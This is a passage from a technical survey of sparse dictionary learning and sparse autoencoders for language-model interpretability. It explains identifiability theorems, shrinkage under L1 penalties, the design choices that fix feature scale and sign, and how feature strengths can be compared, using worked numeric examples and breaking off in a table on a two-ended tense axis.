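Let X be the matrix whose columns are the collected activations. The analyst looks for a dictionary A, whose columns are the atoms, and a matrix S of strengths such that X = AS and S is as sparse as possible. *Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) compares two ways to measure sparsity. One counts the non-zero strengths, and the other, known as the L1 penalty, adds up their absolute values. The count is closer to the intuitive idea, but minimising it is NP-hard even for one activation and a known dictionary, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The count is also sensitive to noise, since a tiny disturbance can make every strength non-zero.

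The count ignores scale. With the earlier atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1), the points P, Q and R need four non-zero strengths however long the atoms are. The L1 penalty depends entirely on scale. The strengths on the three points add up to 6 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 11, and multiplying both atoms by c reduces the sum to 11/c. At c = 10 it is 1.1, and at c = 1,000 it is 0.011. It never reaches 0, because strengths of 0 would not rebuild the data. The penalty therefore has no minimum: for any dictionary, a longer copy of it does better. (Gribonval and Schnass print the range of this factor as 0 to 1, which would raise the penalty. The factor has to exceed 1.)

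Their remedy is to limit the length of every atom to 1. At the minimum, every atom in use has a length of exactly 1, since lengthening a shorter one would lower the penalty. The number 1 is a convention, and a limit of 2 would give the same directions with half the strengths. Using the same limit for every atom matters more, because unequal limits could change which dictionary has the lowest penalty. A contribution of length 6 adds 6 to the penalty if its atom has length 1, but only 3 if its atom has length 2.

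Once the atoms have length 1, the L1 penalty can separate some dictionaries that tie on the number of non-zero strengths. The earlier dictionary with atoms (1, 0) and (3, 1) also rebuilds P, Q and R with four non-zero strengths, but its penalty is 19.5, compared with 12.2 for the original pair. Preferring smaller strengths is a further assumption, and the data could have come from either dictionary. The penalty does not determine the signs, because s and −s have the same absolute value. Two atoms have two possible orders and four combinations of signs, so every minimum has eight equally good versions.

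### Square dictionaries

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, prove a uniqueness theorem for invertible dictionaries, which have as many atoms as dimensions, n. The theorem assumes that each strength is non-zero with probability θ, independently of the others, and that the non-zero values come from a symmetric distribution without heavy tails. It also requires θ to lie between 1/n and a small constant, and the number of activations to exceed a constant times n log n. Under these conditions, with high probability, any other exact factorisation has the same components, apart from their order and a non-zero factor for each, provided its most frequently active component is active on no more inputs than the original's. Since the factor can have any size and either sign, the theorem establishes the lines of the atoms and the relative strengths of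 each component across inputs, but not scale or sign.

The proof concerns one component's strengths across all inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and each component is active on 5% of them, or about 500. A mixture of two components is active wherever either one is, which is about 975 inputs, apart from any where the two cancel exactly. The unmixed components are therefore the sparsest combinations that can be formed from the data. Multiplying a component by −3 does not change its number of non-zero strengths, so the theorem does not determine its scale or sign.

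The theorem requires less data than an older argument, which required k + 1 activations for every possible set of k atoms. For 512 atoms with three active at a time, that is about 89 million activations. The theorem requires a constant multiple of n log n, which is about 3,200 for n = 512, but it does not give the constant.

Spielman and colleagues also give an algorithm, which has to choose a scale and sign to run. It picks one activation and, among the read directions that give that activation a strength of exactly 1, searches for the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths over the whole data set. It then repeats the search with other activations. If a component has strengths of 4 and −2 on two activations, a search that finds it from the first divides all its strengths by 4, while one that finds it from the second divides them by −2, which flips its sign. A better version of the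 algorithm fixes the sum of the strengths on two activations instead. The algorithm's guarantee is weaker than the uniqueness theorem, since it requires on the order of n² log² n activations, each using at most about √n atoms.

The main theorem of Gribonval and Schnass concerns the L1 penalty. It also assumes a square dictionary and independent strengths. Each strength is either zero or Gaussian, and the true atoms have length 1. Let p be the share of inputs on which each component is active, and let an atom's overlap be the square root of the sum of its squared inner products with the other atoms. If p is below 0.8 and every atom's overlap is below 1 − p, then with enough data the true dictionary is very likely a local minimum of the penalty, meaning that no small change to the dictionary lowers it. For example, the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 have an inner product of 0.71, so they meet this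 condition if each is active on less than about 29% of inputs.

This theorem assumes fixed lengths and covers directions and strengths, up to flipping the signs of both together. The result is only local, so a search that starts close to the true dictionary will find it, but one that starts elsewhere might settle on another minimum. Gribonval and Schnass rarely saw such false minima in simulations with two sparse components, and left the question open for higher dimensions.

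Both theorems assume that the strengths are independent and often exactly zero. Such strengths are not Gaussian, so the uniqueness theorem for ICA already covers their data in the limit of unlimited samples, as Spielman and colleagues note. For square dictionaries, sparsity adds guarantees for limited data and another way to search, but no new information about scale or sign.

### More atoms than dimensions

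Sparsity contributes more when the dictionary is overcomplete. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues for more attention to consistency between SAEs, relies on the spark condition. A dictionary satisfies this condition for a given k if no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most k atoms. The earlier atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy it for k = 1 but not for k = 2, since the third is the sum of the other two. In general, any 2k atoms must be linearly independent, so k can be at most half the number of dimensions.

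Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from earlier work on dictionary learning. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both reconstruct a suitable collection of activations exactly, using at most k atoms for each activation, then their atoms are the same except for their order and a non-zero factor for each atom. The corresponding strengths differ only by the inverse factors. These conditions therefore determine the line each atom lies on, but not the unit or sign of any component.

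The theorem uses a collection of activations whose size is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k atoms from the dictionary. For 16 atoms with three active, that is 940,800 activations. For 4,096 atoms with 40 active, a modest size for an SAE, the number has 195 digits. Such a collection is sufficient but not always necessary, since Song and colleagues closely recovered a 16-atom dictionary from 50,000 simulated activations.

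They argue that the theorem explains why TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest strengths on each input, can find consistent components. TopK limits the number of active atoms, and training pushes the reconstruction error towards zero. The spark condition follows if the encoder, given an activation built from any k-sparse set of strengths, returns those strengths. The argument holds if training achieves both zero error and this recovery. Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, though, so it is not enough that two different k-sparse sets of strengths never produce exactly the same activation.

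### Coherence and restricted isometry

Two sparse descriptions can be different and still produce almost the same activation. The risk is greatest when atoms point in similar directions. The coherence of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length 1. If two such atoms have inner product μ and strengths s₁ and s₂, the squared length of the activation they produce is

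s₁² + s₂² + 2μs₁s₂

For μ = 0.6, strengths of 1 and 1 give an activation with a squared length of 3.2, while strengths of 1 and −1 give one with a squared length of 0.8. The squared length of the strengths is 2 in both cases, so the ratio of the activation's squared length to that of the strengths ranges from 0.4 to 1.6. A low ratio is a problem because a large change in the strengths then causes only a small change in the activation, which noise can hide.

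| Inner product of the two atoms | Squared length of activation divided by squared length of strengths | Largest error in the strengths when the activation is off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 to 1.99 | 1.00 |

The restricted isometry property extends this calculation to larger sets of atoms. A dictionary has it at level δ if the ratio stays between 1 − δ and 1 + δ whenever at most a given number of strengths are non-zero. For two atoms, δ is the absolute value of their inner product. For more atoms, small overlaps can add up, so low coherence guarantees a small δ only if the number of active atoms is limited. In a dictionary with coherence 0.01, any 80 atoms have δ of at most 0.79.

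Comparing two descriptions with k atoms each requires the property for 2k atoms, because their difference can involve that many. If δ is below 1 and both descriptions reconstruct the activation to within ε, their strengths differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.6, the bound is 0.16, as in the table.

This bound applies to the strengths when the dictionary is already known, including the lengths and signs of its atoms. The restricted isometry property cannot determine those lengths or signs. Flipping an atom's sign does not affect the property, because it covers positive and negative strengths alike. Doubling every atom multiplies all the ratios by 4, so the property makes sense only after the analyst has fixed the lengths at about 1. When the dictionary is unknown, the best possible result is again recovery up to order and sign if the lengths are fixed, and up to order, sign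 and scale if they are not.

Verifying the property directly is hopeless for a large dictionary. With 4,096 atoms there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets of 40.

### What reconstruction leaves open in sparse autoencoders

Training an SAE mainly rewards good reconstruction, and the encoder does not search for the sparsest description of each activation. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) ask what we could learn from perfect reconstruction if a network's activations were sums of true features with directions of length 1 and non-negative strengths.

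Tang and colleagues assume that features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one. The loss is then approximately a sum of separate terms, one per feature, and they prove that this sum is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every true direction presented alone. If the SAE has more atoms than there are true features, these equations leave some of its parameters free. In one of their examples, with four true directions, an SAE reached almost zero loss although none of its learned directions matched them. That example and the number of free parameters support the claim that such solutions exist, but the paper has no theorem about how common they are.

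In a small example of how they arise, the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has the atoms (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Each atom's strength is its inner product with the activation, or zero if that is negative. For the activation (1, 0), the first two atoms have strengths of 0.71 each, and their contributions add up to (1, 0). For (0, 1), the SAE uses the first and third atoms in the same way. It reconstructs every activation with non-negative entries exactly, including (3, 1), even though each atom is 45 degrees from the nearest true direction.

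This SAE needs two active atoms for an activation that contains one feature, and their strengths add up to 1.41 instead of 1, so an L1 penalty would favour the true dictionary here. A limit of one active atom would rule out the false solution, because a single atom can rebuild (1, 0) only if it lies along the same line. Zero reconstruction loss does not guarantee the correct direction, strength, sign or scale. Any guarantee has to come from how strictly the SAE enforces sparsity or from outside information. Tang and colleagues use outside information in feature anchoring, which pulls some atoms towards directions that the analyst already knows.

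The paper also states the approximation behind its theorem only for features that are each active on at most 1/n of inputs, where n is the number of features. At exactly 1/n, the error bound equals the largest possible loss, so it gives no information. It becomes useful only for much rarer features. The paper's main synthetic benchmark has 1,000 features that are each active on about 1% of inputs, or about ten per input, which is above the theorem's limit of 0.1%. The 45-degree construction does not depend on the approximation, since it rebuilds mixtures of the two features exactly.

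### Features that split

The classical theorems fix the number of atoms in advance, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) defines a weaker kind of uniqueness that allows for this. A set of features is ε-identifiable if every other acceptable description of the same data contains, for each feature, a separate group of one or more directions that can be combined with non-negative weights to give a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε with that feature.

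A description can therefore split a feature and still count as a match. The direction (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1). An activation of (2, 0) has strength 2 on the unsplit feature. After the split, with both new atoms scaled to length 1, it has strength 1.41 on each. Both descriptions satisfy the definition because it compares only directions. Even if the length and sign of every atom were fixed, the feature's strength would still depend on how finely the dictionary splits it.

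Chen and colleagues prove that identifiable features exist under a set of conditions on the data:

- Each input contains at most a fixed number of features, all with non-negative strengths.
- A feature's average strength, when it is present, is neither very small nor very large.
- Any two features have nearly perpendicular directions.
- Among the inputs that contain a given feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√n.

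With 10,000 features, the last condition means that each feature must be active on less than 1% of the inputs where any other given feature is active. This would exclude the split of (1, 0) above, because the two halves always occur together, so that example shows only what the definition allows. The theorem is also asymptotic. It states that ε approaches zero as the problem grows, but doesn't give a value for a dictionary of a particular size.

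The theorem covers direction, and it also covers sign because the model forbids negative strengths. Chen and colleagues justify this restriction by arguing that the opposite of a feature's direction would often represent a different or contradictory concept. The theorem assumes this claim about how networks represent concepts. They acknowledge that the theorem does not determine scale. Their model also requires the strengths on each input to form a vector of length 1, which discards the input's overall size, as row normalisation does in ICA Lens.

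### When the strengths are stable too

The uniqueness results so far either require exact reconstruction or leave out the strengths. Nelson and colleagues address both limitations in their paper on identifiable SAEs. They also prove a negative result, that two SAEs can share a dictionary and still disagree about strengths, using four atoms in a plane. One version uses (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. An encoder limited to two active atoms can describe the activation (3, 3) exactly with strengths of 3 and 3 on the first pair, or √5 and √5 (about 2.24 each) on the second. All four atoms have length 1 and all the strengths are positive, so fixing the atoms' length and banning negative strengths would not rule out either description.

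The restricted isometry property fails here because subtracting one description from the other gives non-zero strengths that produce a zero activation. But the full construction in the proof is extreme, because it places every atom in a subspace with only k dimensions, where k is the number of active atoms. An SAE with such a dictionary could reconstruct only activations close to that subspace.

For their positive result, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property, requiring it only for the combined set of atoms active on any two inputs in the data. If two SAEs satisfy this condition with δ below 1 and their reconstruction errors are small enough on every input, they have nearly the same atoms and strengths, up to order and sign. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem leaves the sign undetermined, and the scale is a convention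 because atoms are defined to have length 1.

The theorem has further conditions, and the geometry behind the proof explains the main one. If each input has two active atoms, all activations that use atoms 1 and 2 lie close to one plane, and those that use atoms 1 and 3 lie close to another. The two planes meet in the line of atom 1. A second SAE with low error must have nearly the same planes and therefore nearly the same line. This argument requires every atom to have two observed sets of active atoms that share only that atom. If atoms 1 and 2 always appeared together, the data would not be enough to separate them. The sign stays undetermined because every line contains two opposite vectors of length 1.

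The strengths within each active set must also vary enough to fill out the whole plane, or its equivalent in higher dimensions. When Nelson and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, they found that their original version of this condition was too weak. They replaced it with a stronger one after the paper was accepted.

The theorem is more useful for identifying what matters than for certifying a particular SAE. With 40 active atoms and δ = 0.5, it requires a reconstruction error of at most 0.27% of a constant that depends on how widely the strengths vary. In the corrected proof, this constant shrinks rapidly as the number of possible active sets grows, and for 4,096 atoms the permitted error is far below anything training could reach. The SAEs in the paper had mean squared errors of about 0.15 to 0.18 on activations from the language model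 Pythia-160M that were scaled to length 1.

The experiments also do not verify the isometry condition. For each input, Nelson and colleagues take the 80 atoms with the largest strengths before sparsification and compute the mean squared difference between 1 and the eigenvalues of the atoms' inner-product matrix. Adding this quantity to the training loss lowered it from 0.183 to 0.114 on Pythia-160M. For random directions in a space of the same 768 dimensions, the value would be about 0.10, so the trained atoms overlapped only slightly more than random ones. But δ depends on the eigenvalue farthest from 1, not on the average, and for 80 random directions that eigenvalue would typically be about 0.75 away from 1. With δ at 0.75, the strengths of two SAEs with identical atoms could still differ by up to four times the reconstruction error.

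## How does a sparse autoencoder set the size of a feature?

The theorems about sparse dictionaries don't determine each component's unit, so it has to be set by convention. In an SAE, where components are usually called features, that convention is part of the training recipe and differs between designs. A feature's strength before any threshold is called its pre-activation, and it includes a learned constant, the bias. An activation function then sets some pre-activations to zero and passes on the rest as strengths. The simplest common choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

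### Scale rules in six designs

Rescaling a feature by a positive number c means multiplying its atom by c and dividing its read direction, its bias and any threshold by c. The table shows how this affects the training objective in six common designs.

| Design | How it enforces sparsity | Does rescaling one feature leave the objective unchanged? | What fixes the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Penalises the sum of the strengths | No, longer atoms lower the penalty | Atoms of length 1 |
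| L1 weighted by decoder norm | Penalises each strength times its atom's length | Yes | A convention applied after training |
| Gated | Penalises the pre-activations of a separate gate | No, unless the penalty is weighted by atom length | Atoms of length 1 |
| JumpReLU | Penalises the number of active features | Yes | A convention, such as length 1 |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest strengths on each input | No, the feature's rank changes | Atoms of length 1 |
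| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest strengths across a batch of inputs | No, the feature's rank changes | Atoms of length 1 |

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) train SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, with a penalty that multiplies each strength by the length of its atom. This product is the length of the feature's contribution, so atoms can have any length during training, whereas a plain L1 penalty requires a fixed length. After training, they report the product as the feature's activation, which therefore has the same unit as in an SAE with atoms of length 1.

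A JumpReLU function has a threshold for each feature. It zeroes pre-activations below the threshold and leaves those above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train SAEs that use this function with a penalty on the number of active features, regardless of how strongly they activate. Halving a feature's strengths and threshold while doubling its atom therefore leaves the objective unchanged, but it can change how the SAE trains. A count has no useful gradient, so the training procedure adjusts each threshold using only the pre-activations in a narrow window around it. The window is 0.001 wide, for activations scaled to a mean square of 1, and halving the strengths and threshold brings more pre-activations into it.

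*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK and trains on reconstruction error alone. An atom's length matters even without a penalty, because TopK selects features by their strength. For example, the earlier atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1) represent the activation R = (3, 1) with strengths of 2 and 1. If k is 1, TopK keeps the first feature, and the reconstruction is (2, 0), with a squared error of 2. If the first atom is made four times as long, its strength falls to 0.5. TopK then keeps the second feature instead, and the reconstruction is (1, 1), with a squared error of 4. Rescaling every feature by the same factor would not change the selection, so only the relative scales affect which features TopK keeps. When all atoms have length 1, TopK keeps the features with the longest contributions.

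The strengths also depend on the scale of the input. Templeton and colleagues multiply all activations by one number, chosen so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each activation's entries and then scale each activation separately to length 1. The scale also affects training, because doubling every activation and every strength multiplies the squared error by 4 but an L1 penalty by only 2. The penalty's coefficient would have to double to keep the same balance. Templeton and colleagues use a coefficient of 5 and warn that this value is relevant only with their normalisation.

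### Why an L1 penalty shrinks strengths

Even when atoms have a fixed length, an L1 penalty pushes the strengths down. Suppose that an activation is a times an atom of length 1, and the SAE gives the atom a strength z of at least 0. Training then minimises

(a − z)² + λz

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The derivative with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when

z = a − λ/2

If the strength a is below λ/2, the best z is 0. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 comes out as 0.9, a loss of 10%, while a strength of 0.2 comes out as 0.1, a loss of 50%. No single factor corrects both, since multiplying by 1.11 restores the 0.9 to 1 but raises the 0.1 only to 0.11.

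Adding 0.1 to every non-zero strength would undo the shrinkage in this example, but not when active atoms overlap. If two active atoms have inner product μ, then by the same calculation each strength shrinks by λ/2 divided by 1 + μ. With λ = 0.2, that is about 0.06 when μ is 0.6 and 0.25 when μ is −0.6. The correction for one feature therefore depends on which other features are active on the same input.

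Weighting the penalty by atom length makes it independent of the units of z, but it still biases every strength downwards. The length of the contribution replaces z in the formula and falls by λ/2 in the same way.

ReLU can itself make a feature's estimated size too small, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain in the JumpReLU paper. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is 1 when the feature is present, and other features push it up to 0.3 when the feature is absent. An encoder with ReLU can remove these false positives by lowering its bias by 0.3, but it then returns 0.7 when the feature is present. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 removes them and still returns 1.

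### Repairs in 2024

Gao and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey with pointing out that SAEs exhibit shrinkage, an effect statisticians already knew from regression with an L1 penalty. Early in 2024, Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs with 2,048 features on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. The reconstructions had on average 84% to 89% of the length of the original activations in the first five layers, and 99.5% in the last.

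They corrected this by multiplying each feature's strength by its own learned factor. They froze the encoder, so that the same features stayed active, and trained the factors without a penalty. This cut the reconstruction error by 6%. Running the model on the reconstructions instead of the original activations raises its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and the factors removed 16% of that increase. Training the atoms and the constant offset as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%.

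The formula for a single atom predicts that weak features need larger factors and that a feature's frequency makes no difference. In the layer analysed most closely, the factors fell with strength, with a correlation of −0.71 on a log scale. But the factors also rose with frequency, with a correlation of 0.79, so the formula leaves out something that affects them in a real SAE.

Later that year, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the encoder instead. In an ordinary SAE, the encoder's output determines both whether a feature is active and how strong it is. A gated SAE splits these tasks between two paths. One, the gate, determines only whether the feature is active, and the other estimates its strength. The two paths use the same read direction, up to a learned positive scale factor,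 but have separate biases.

In a gated SAE, the L1 penalty applies only to the gate's pre-activations. The penalty may shrink them, but the main reconstruction uses only whether they are positive. This on-or-off decision passes no gradient back to the gate, so a further loss term trains the gate's pre-activations to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. A training step takes up to 50% more compute as a result, but gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for comparable reconstruction.

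"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" measures shrinkage with γ, the number that the reconstructions must be divided by to bring them as close as possible to the activations. A value below 1 means the reconstructions are too small. Gated SAEs had γ close to 1 on a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B. SAEs with a plain L1 penalty had lower values, and on the one-layer model their γ fell further as the penalty grew.

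The paper also tested whether correcting the feature strengths would have been enough. The researchers froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and learned a scaling factor and a shift for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the gated SAE's advantage. The penalty had apparently also led the ordinary SAE to learn worse read and write directions, which adjusting the strengths cannot fix.

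JumpReLU SAEs avoid shrinkage by adding a fixed penalty for each active feature. For a single atom with strength a and estimate z, the loss is (a − z)², plus λ if z is above 0. The best z is exactly a if a² is greater than λ, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.2, the cut-off is about 0.45, so a strength of 1 stays at 1 but a strength of 0.2 becomes 0. Features that remain active have no downward bias. An L1 penalty with the same coefficient would have reduced the strength of 0.2 to 0.1.

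Gao and colleagues checked the strengths more directly by recording which features a trained encoder activated, then searching for the non-negative strengths on those features that minimised the reconstruction error. For SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the optimised strengths were higher on average than the encoder's. For TopK SAEs, they were not higher on average, and the changes were smaller. The search still reduced the error noticeably for both, so TopK's strengths showed no systematic shrinkage but were not optimal.

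### How to measure shrinkage

The length of a reconstruction is an unreliable sign of shrinkage, because an SAE whose atoms point in slightly wrong directions should produce short reconstructions anyway. Suppose the activation is (5, 0) and the only atom is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. Without any penalty, the best strength is their inner product, 4. The reconstruction is then (3.2, 2.4), which has a squared error of 9 and only 80% of the activation's length. A strength of 5 would match the length but raise the squared error to 10.

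Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, raised this objection in an online forum after the gated paper first appeared. He noticed that the paper's formula for γ did not follow from the definition of γ. He also argued that if two vectors of equal length point in different directions, shrinking one slightly brings it closer to the other. Measures of shrinkage might therefore show a bias in any imperfect SAE, whether or not a penalty caused it.

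The paper's researchers replied that they had devised γ for exactly this reason, instead of using a simple ratio of lengths. They agreed that their derivation was wrong and corrected the formula to

γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of x̂·x

where x is the activation and x̂ its reconstruction. The mistake had little effect when γ was close to 1, and the corrected graph led to the same conclusion. The published paper thanks Marks for finding the error. It also notes that the reconstructions of an unbiased but imperfect SAE must have a smaller mean squared length than the activations.

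In the example, the reconstruction is 20% shorter than the activation because the feature's direction is wrong, but the corrected γ is still 16/16 = 1. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 would lower the strength to 3.9 and γ to 0.975. The corrected γ therefore separates the effect of the penalty from that of the wrong direction.

Marks's objection applies to ratios of lengths like Wright and Sharkey's. After their more extensive repair, which had no penalty, the reconstructions in the first five layers were still only 92% to 98% as long as the activations. Between 20% and 55% of the original shortfall remained, depending on the layer. Imperfect atoms or missing features could explain much of it, although the frozen encoder may also have preserved some effects of the penalty.

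γ can be 1 even when the strengths are wrong. If the real feature in the example is (1, 0) with strength 5, the SAE still returns 4. Because γ is an average over inputs, strengths that are too high on some inputs can also cancel out strengths that are too low on others.

### Shrinkage in later work

Newer designs mostly avoid the plain L1 penalty. According to Naihin and Stambler's *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), the 2025 SAE benchmark SAEBench uses BatchTopK by default. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, uses TopK specifically to reduce the bias from L1. It describes TopK as decoupling sparsity from the size of the strengths. This is true of the loss, which no longer penalizes large strengths, but TopK still selects features by size.

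Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, keep an L1 penalty but give each feature its own weight. The weight is low for features whose recent average strength is high and high for features whose average is low. They add a penalty on the squares of the strengths, which makes the encoder's task more stable. For a single atom of length 1, their loss is

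½(a − z)² + λ₁wz + λ₂z²

and, when a is above λ₁w, the best strength is

z = (a − λ₁w) / (1 + 2λ₂)

As the weight w approaches 0, the constant loss disappears, but the division by 1 + 2λ₂ remains. If λ₂ = 0.05, every strength would be about 9% too low. This is a milder problem than ordinary shrinkage because multiplying by a single factor corrects both strong and weak activations.

The claim that adaptive weights eliminate shrinkage is also more convincing for common features than for rare ones, because the average that sets the weight includes inputs on which the feature is inactive. A feature with strength 10 on 0.1% of inputs has an average of 0.01, while one with strength 1 on 5% of inputs has an average of 0.05. The rarer feature can therefore receive the heavier penalty despite being ten times as strong when active. Atom length also affects the weight, because doubling an atom's length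 would halve the strengths it needs, which would halve the average and raise the weight. Chaudhry and colleagues rescale the atoms after each training step. Their argument about shrinkage is mainly theoretical, and their experiments focus on reconstruction, sparsity and features that never activate.

### How the length of the input enters a strength

Removing shrinkage still leaves a strength that depends on the length of the activation as well as its direction. Apart from the bias, a pre-activation is

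‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos(w, x)

where w is the read direction and x is the activation after the SAE has subtracted its offset. If x becomes ten times as long without changing direction, this product becomes ten times as large.

Naihin and Stambler argue that this is the wrong measure for most modern language models, because these models use RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream by its length before each layer processes it. The next layer therefore receives almost the same input from two activations that differ only in length. In a test without an SAE, swapping the directions of two random activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. Length still matters somewhat, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised stream, where it makes less difference to a long vector than to a short one.

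Their alternative, the cosine-scored SAE, gives every read direction length 1 and computes the pre-activation as

eᵇ · ‖x‖ᵃ · cos(w, x) + bias

The exponent a, which is not the strength from the earlier formulas, controls how much an activation's length affects its score. When a is 0, only the direction matters, and when a is 1, the score is an inner product scaled by eᵇ. The SAE learns a and b during training. In the main experiment, a single exponent shared by all features settled at about 0.26, so an activation 100 times as long would score about 3.3 times as high. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

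The difference matters most with BatchTopK, because keeping a feature on one token can displace a feature on another. The invented example below has two tokens and a shared budget of two active features. It leaves out the biases and sets b to 0.

| Token | Length of activation | Cosines with two features | Inner products | Scores with a = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 9 and 5 | 1.64 and 0.91 |
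| B | 100 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 20 and 10 | 0.66 and 0.33 |

With inner products, token B takes both places even though its activation is nearly orthogonal to both features. Token A takes both with the learned exponent.

Naihin and Stambler compared the standard SAE and the cosine version with separate exponents on the language model Qwen3-8B. Both had 65,536 features, with an average of 80 active per token, and explained about 77% of the variance in the activations. The researchers then tried to recognise classes of text, such as languages or types of code, from the single best feature. Average accuracy over eight data sets was 66.7% for the standard SAE and 81.3% for the cosine version. The standard SAE did better only on sentiment, by 3.5 percentage points, perhaps because the activation's length carries useful information there.

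On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations, which is the opposite error to shrinkage. The overall score didn't reflect this error because it measures errors relative to the much larger variance across all tokens. The cosine SAE's reconstructions were far closer, at 0.55 times the length of the activations, but its feature strengths are evidently not accurate measurements of size on these tokens either.

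The paper attributes about 87% of the gap in accuracy to features that the standard SAE never learned. But some of the advantage seems to come from how the SAE computes strengths rather than from which atoms it has. In another experiment, the researchers kept a trained SAE's weights and changed only the formula for the score. Accuracy then depended on the formula in use, while reconstruction still depended on the formula used in training.

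The method also works in fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. The gain was only 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B, and there was no gain in the deep layers of three models with LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation that also subtracts the mean of the entries. Naihin and Stambler did not test gated or JumpReLU SAEs. They found smaller gains with ordinary TopK, so competition between tokens cannot be the whole explanation.

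Gao et al. and Chaudhry et al. divide each activation by its length before it enters the SAE. This also removes length from the score, and it removes length from the reconstruction target, as row normalisation does in ICA Lens. A cosine-scored SAE still has to reconstruct the original activation at full size. This requirement may explain why training failed when Naihin and Stambler fixed the exponent at 0, since the feature strengths then carried no direct information about length.

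### Which quantities can be compared across features

Within one SAE and on one input, the lengths of different features' contributions can be compared in all six designs in the table and in cosine-scored SAEs. If the atoms have length 1, these lengths equal the strengths. Thresholds can be compared once each is multiplied by its atom's length.

Shrinkage distorts these comparisons even when the units match. In the earlier example, true strengths of 1 and 0.2 came out as 0.9 and 0.1, so a ratio of 5 became a ratio of 9. With an L1 penalty, the order of two clearly different contributions is therefore more reliable than their ratio. If two contributions are close and their features shrink by different amounts, even the order can be wrong.

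A comparison of two features' sizes on one input may not hold on another, even if both activations point in the same direction. For example, suppose two features in a cosine-scored SAE have exponents of 0 and 0.5 on the activation's length. Ignoring biases, making the activation 100 times as long leaves the first feature's score unchanged and multiplies the second's by ten.

To compare feature sizes across SAEs, an analyst can either undo the normalisation of the inputs or divide the length of each contribution by the length of the activation, measured from the same origin. Undoing the normalisation takes one factor for the whole data set with the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, but a separate length for each token with those of Gao and colleagues. Neither kind of scaling changes the ratio of lengths, so it can also be used across layers and models, though it is still not a share of the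 activation.

Strengths expressed relative to a feature's own range cannot be used to compare the size of different features' contributions. In the automated labelling test in the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues converted each feature's strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10 before showing them to a language model. That scale suits a test of whether a description predicts when a feature is strong, but a 10 for one feature can stand for a much smaller contribution than a 3 for another.

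## Can one sparse feature have two signs?

The recipe that sets a feature's size in an SAE usually sets its sign too. ReLU, JumpReLU and the usual TopK function fix the sign, but not the unit, by returning only strengths of zero or more. If a feature contributes 2 times its atom on some input, reversing the atom's sign would require a strength of −2, which these encoders cannot produce.

The rule does not always determine the sign if the SAE also has a constant offset, as most do. Suppose a feature adds 3 times its atom when present and nothing when absent. An analyst could add that contribution to the offset, flip the atom, and give it a strength of 3 whenever the feature is absent. Both descriptions reconstruct every activation without negative strengths, but sparsity favours the one that is active on fewer inputs.

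*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the atom's sign for data that vary along a single line, assuming atoms of length 1, an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder. When the penalty is small, the best offset is the median of the data. If the feature is present on 30% of inputs, the median is its "off" value and the atom points towards its "on" value. If the feature is present on 70% of inputs, the median is its "on" value, so the atom points towards its "off" value and is active on the 30% of inputs that lack the feature. The sign therefore depends on the data set, as it does under the skewness rule for ICA.

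### The cost of an axis with two ends

Suppose a network represents tense along one direction t of length 1, with past at −2, present at 0 and future at 2. The table shows three ways to describe this representation exactly.

| Tense | One signed atom, t | Two non-negative atoms, t and −t | One non-negative atom, t, with the offset at the past end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | −2 | 0 and 2 | 0 |
| Present | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
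| Future | 2 | 2 and 0 | 4 |

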